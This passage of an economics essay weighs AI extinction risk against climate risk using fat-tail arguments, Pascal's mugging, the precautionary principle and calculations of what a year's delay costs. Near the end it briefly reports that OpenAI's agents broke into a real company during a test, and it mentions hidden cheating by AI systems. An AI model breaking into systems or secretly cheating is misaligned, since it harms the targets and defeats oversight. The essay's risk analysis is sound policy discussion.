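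His argument is about *fat tails*. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is 100 times less likely, the next two add only $1 billion and $0.1 billion to the expected loss, so an analyst can safely ignore the rest. But if each is only five times less likely, the next two add $20 billion and $40 billion, and the total grows without limit as the analyst includes larger losses.

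Weitzman thought climate change had a fat tail because people can't learn the odds of extreme warming from experience. Even if the true odds fall quickly as warming gets more extreme, anyone estimating them from limited data has to allow for the possibility that outcomes vary more widely than they think. Losses also hurt more as people get poorer. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows so steeply as consumption approaches zero that the expected harm is infinite. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

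He assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, based on 22 studies of climate sensitivity and an allowance for carbon escaping from thawing soils. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They look too high now that the IPCC has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, although that range leaves out some of the slow releases that worried him.

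An infinite loss is useless for setting a budget, so Weitzman put a finite value on the survival of civilisation. If survival is worth 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Nobody knows the right value, and the same formula gives 33% if survival is worth 100 times yearly consumption and 98% if it is worth 10,000 times.

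William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed his reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If the loss were infinite, he points out, people would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. He thinks it is more realistic to treat the end of all consumption as an extremely large but finite loss.

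Nordhaus also tried to show that the tail isn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. He took ice cores covering 400,000 years as evidence that climate sensitivity could not be above about 12°C. He then examined how often output fell steeply in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at about 1.1% of cases, but larger falls became rare too quickly to meet the theorem's conditions.

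In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to the first of these papers, Weitzman said that a limit on temperature wouldn't limit how much people would suffer at that temperature. He also noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of formula for human welfare in his own models.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. But Weitzman's broader point holds without it, because the spread from 33% to 98% shows that even a finite answer can depend heavily on a value nobody knows. The record of national economies is also weak evidence against him, because other countries can send food and take in refugees when one country collapses, but nobody could if the whole world collapsed.

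### Whether the fat-tail argument applies to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of disasters that might deserve the same analysis. He felt none of them was nearly as serious as climate change, but admitted this was perhaps only "raw intuition". He examined two of them, genetically modified crops and asteroids. Natural selection has already acted on countless combinations of genes, which makes a runaway crop unlikely, and astronomers know roughly how often asteroids strike. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence, so by his own tests AI belongs in the same category as climate change.

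The mathematics fits AI less well. The theorem concerns something like temperature, which can keep getting worse, while extinction is a single outcome whose probability is uncertain but can't exceed 100%. If that probability is anywhere near Anna's, AI risk would dominate a cost-benefit analysis even without a fat tail.

Weitzman's warning against treating a small and uncertain probability as zero does apply to AI. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben's estimate is right and a 10% chance that Anna's is. Her own probability of extinction is the weighted average, just over 1%, which implies about 80 million expected deaths. She should therefore rank AI above warming even though she thinks Ben is probably right. High estimates strongly influence averages like this. A sceptic could fairly reply that anyone can gain influence by naming a high number, so Carol needs good reasons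 for giving Anna's estimate even a 10% chance.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the worst outcomes matter for policy only if some policy can change their probability. If nobody could do anything about a hostile superintelligence, for example, its probability would not justify any spending.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected-loss reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. In a story philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises a larger fortune. However little you trust him, he can always name a sum large enough to make handing over your wallet look like a good bet. *Fanaticism* is the view that you should accept such bets whenever the prize is large enough, no matter how small the probability.

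Critics of AI warnings sometimes say that the extinction argument works like the mugger's, with billions of lives in place of the fortune.

Small risks can add up to a large one, which is a problem for the remedy of ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and 1,000 laboratories each have a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The government would ignore each laboratory's risk, although the combined risk is about one in 2,000. Another remedy, which Nordhaus suggested, is to cap the harm assigned to any outcome, but then somebody has to choose the cap.

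The best reply to these critics is that many estimates of AI risk aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260, slightly higher than the death rate that led Americans to give up 4% of their output during the pandemic. People can dispute the estimate, but the mugging story doesn't help to resolve that disagreement, which is about evidence.

This reply doesn't help anyone who agrees with Ben. At his probability of one in 100,000, AI can outrank warming only if he counts people who haven't been born. If a quadrillion people might otherwise live in the future, his expected loss is ten billion lives, more than the number alive today. His conclusion then depends on a very small probability and a guess at an enormous population, so the charge of fanaticism is much stronger. Jones avoided this problem by leaving future generations out of his main calculation.

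A single donation or law will usually change the risk only slightly, even if the risk is large. Acting for the sake of such a small change isn't fanaticism. One voter in an election or one household that insulates its roof also makes only a slight difference, but all these actions make sense because many small contributions can have a large combined effect.

### Precaution when delay is also risky

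The *precautionary principle* is an older answer to disputed probabilities. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

The mild version of the precautionary principle fits both climate change and AI, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend. The strict version fails whenever every choice might be disastrous. A company can't prove that building a superintelligence is safe, but nobody can prove that stopping is safe either, since a less careful company or country might build one first, or an engineered plague might strike that a superintelligence could have stopped.

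Weitzman called his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", and asked whether it would stop all progress if people took it too literally. He also described two kinds of irreversible mistake in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and a country that spends trillions on clean energy can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. Remedies such as nuclear power and reflecting sunlight have their own worst cases.

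Still, some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. People could resume building AI after an unnecessary pause, although they couldn't bring back anyone who had died waiting for a cure. Extinction couldn't be corrected at all. This is a good reason to give up some benefits to keep options open, but how much it is reasonable to give up again depends on the probabilities.

### How a year's delay would affect the total risk

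Delaying superintelligence would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tries to compare the two effects. He distinguishes *state risks*, such as nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from *step risks*, which come from a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence.

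On Ord's figures, climate change, other environmental damage and nuclear war each carry a one-in-1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century. Spread evenly, their combined risk is:

3 × 0.1% / 100 years = 0.003% a year

If a safe superintelligence would end all three dangers, delaying it by a year adds 0.003 percentage points of risk from them. On extinction risk alone, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by more than that, or about one in 33,000. The threshold is probably lower, because Ord's figures also include catastrophes that leave survivors.

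McAleese guessed that each extra year of safety research would reduce AI risk by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times the threshold for delay to be worthwhile. He assumed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk, and that researchers would remove that risk at a steady rate over 50 years. These are rough guesses, but delay would still be worthwhile if the yearly reduction were 100 times smaller. Ben puts the total risk from AI at 0.001%, so even a year of research that removed all of it would not meet the threshold.

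McAleese goes too far when he suggests that people could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. At 0.003% a year, the risk would add up to about 3% over 1,000 years, ten times his figure for a century.

Delay also looks less attractive once other new technologies are included. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other man-made dangers, some of them unforeseen, add up to about 8% per century. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these too, the threshold rises to about 0.09 percentage points a year, still well below McAleese's guess. However, AI might help people engineer a pandemic, in which case delaying AI would reduce that danger too.

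Waiting could increase the risk from AI. If computer chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, more groups, including some with no safety staff, will be able to afford to build a superintelligence when the pause ends. McAleese calls this a *hardware overhang*. A war could also break up any agreement between countries and restart the race in worse conditions. A pause that covers chip production would avoid some of this but be harder to negotiate.

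### The benefits that delay would postpone

The 0.003% threshold leaves out any benefits a safe superintelligence might bring other than preventing catastrophes. The largest of these could be longer lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75% chance of extinction.

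| What a year's delay would cost | Reduction in AI risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| Risk from climate, other environmental damage and nuclear war | 0.003 percentage points |
| The same, plus risk from other new technologies | About 0.09 points |
| Half of a year's deaths | About 0.4 points |
| All of a year's deaths | 0.75 points |

The first two rows compare risks of existential catastrophe, and the last two compare deaths among people now alive. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year is only slightly above the figure in the last row. That row is an extreme case, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would quickly cure ageing. But it shows that delay is a much closer decision for people who expect enormous medical benefits.

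How much risk to accept also depends on what people would gain. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers whether to develop an AI that makes everyone much richer but has a one-off chance of killing them all. A person who gains equally from each doubling of income would accept a 33% risk. People who gain less from each further doubling would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25%.

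In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will otherwise die. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence can raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, although he doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable. A 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 42 more years, about as long as many adults have left.

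This argument has the same weakness as the mugger's offer: it lets a small chance of an enormous prize outweigh a near-certain death. It also leaves out future generations and the value people place on humanity continuing after them. In the posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that other important factors would affect the best date and warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65.

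Delay might also postpone help with the climate, such as cheaper ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A delay of a year or two would probably matter little, because engineers could go on using existing AI during a pause on more powerful systems, and even a superintelligence couldn't cool the oceans quickly. Conversely, cutting emissions might slightly reduce the danger from AI. McAleese suggests that severe warming could make countries desperate enough to take reckless risks with new technology.

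### Measures that are worthwhile under either view

Anna and Ben could still agree on many policies. At $10 million a life, a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it saves 100 people. If its ordinary benefits alone would save that many, Ben should support it, and Anna has an additional reason to.

Defences against engineered diseases are a good example. Benthall doubts much of the talk about AI and extinction, but he argues that anyone who fears an artificial virus should want stronger public health institutions and laws that make its creators liable, whether or not they used AI. Disease monitoring and faster vaccine production would also help against natural outbreaks. Such programmes could easily save 100 lives even if AI played no part.

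Better security at AI companies meets the same standard. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test, so stronger sandboxes and independent inspection would prevent ordinary crimes as well as more serious harm. Clean power saves people from air pollution as well as warming. Food reserves would help after a failed harvest, an attack on the power grid or a nuclear war.

McAleese adds AI safety research and efforts to keep peace between the major powers, which he considers very likely to help across a wide range of futures. Safety research is slightly less certain to help than he suggests, because a method that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them easier to sell, so companies might deploy them sooner. Research on detecting hidden cheating by AI systems seems less likely to speed up deployment.

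Anna and Ben would probably still disagree about a long international halt to AI development, which would be very expensive and worthwhile only if the danger is considerable. But governments could prepare for one without deciding to impose it. They could track the largest collections of AI chips, agree in advance which test results would justify a pause, and work out how to check that other countries were complying. Ben could think of the cost of these preparations as an insurance premium, even though he never expects to need a halt.
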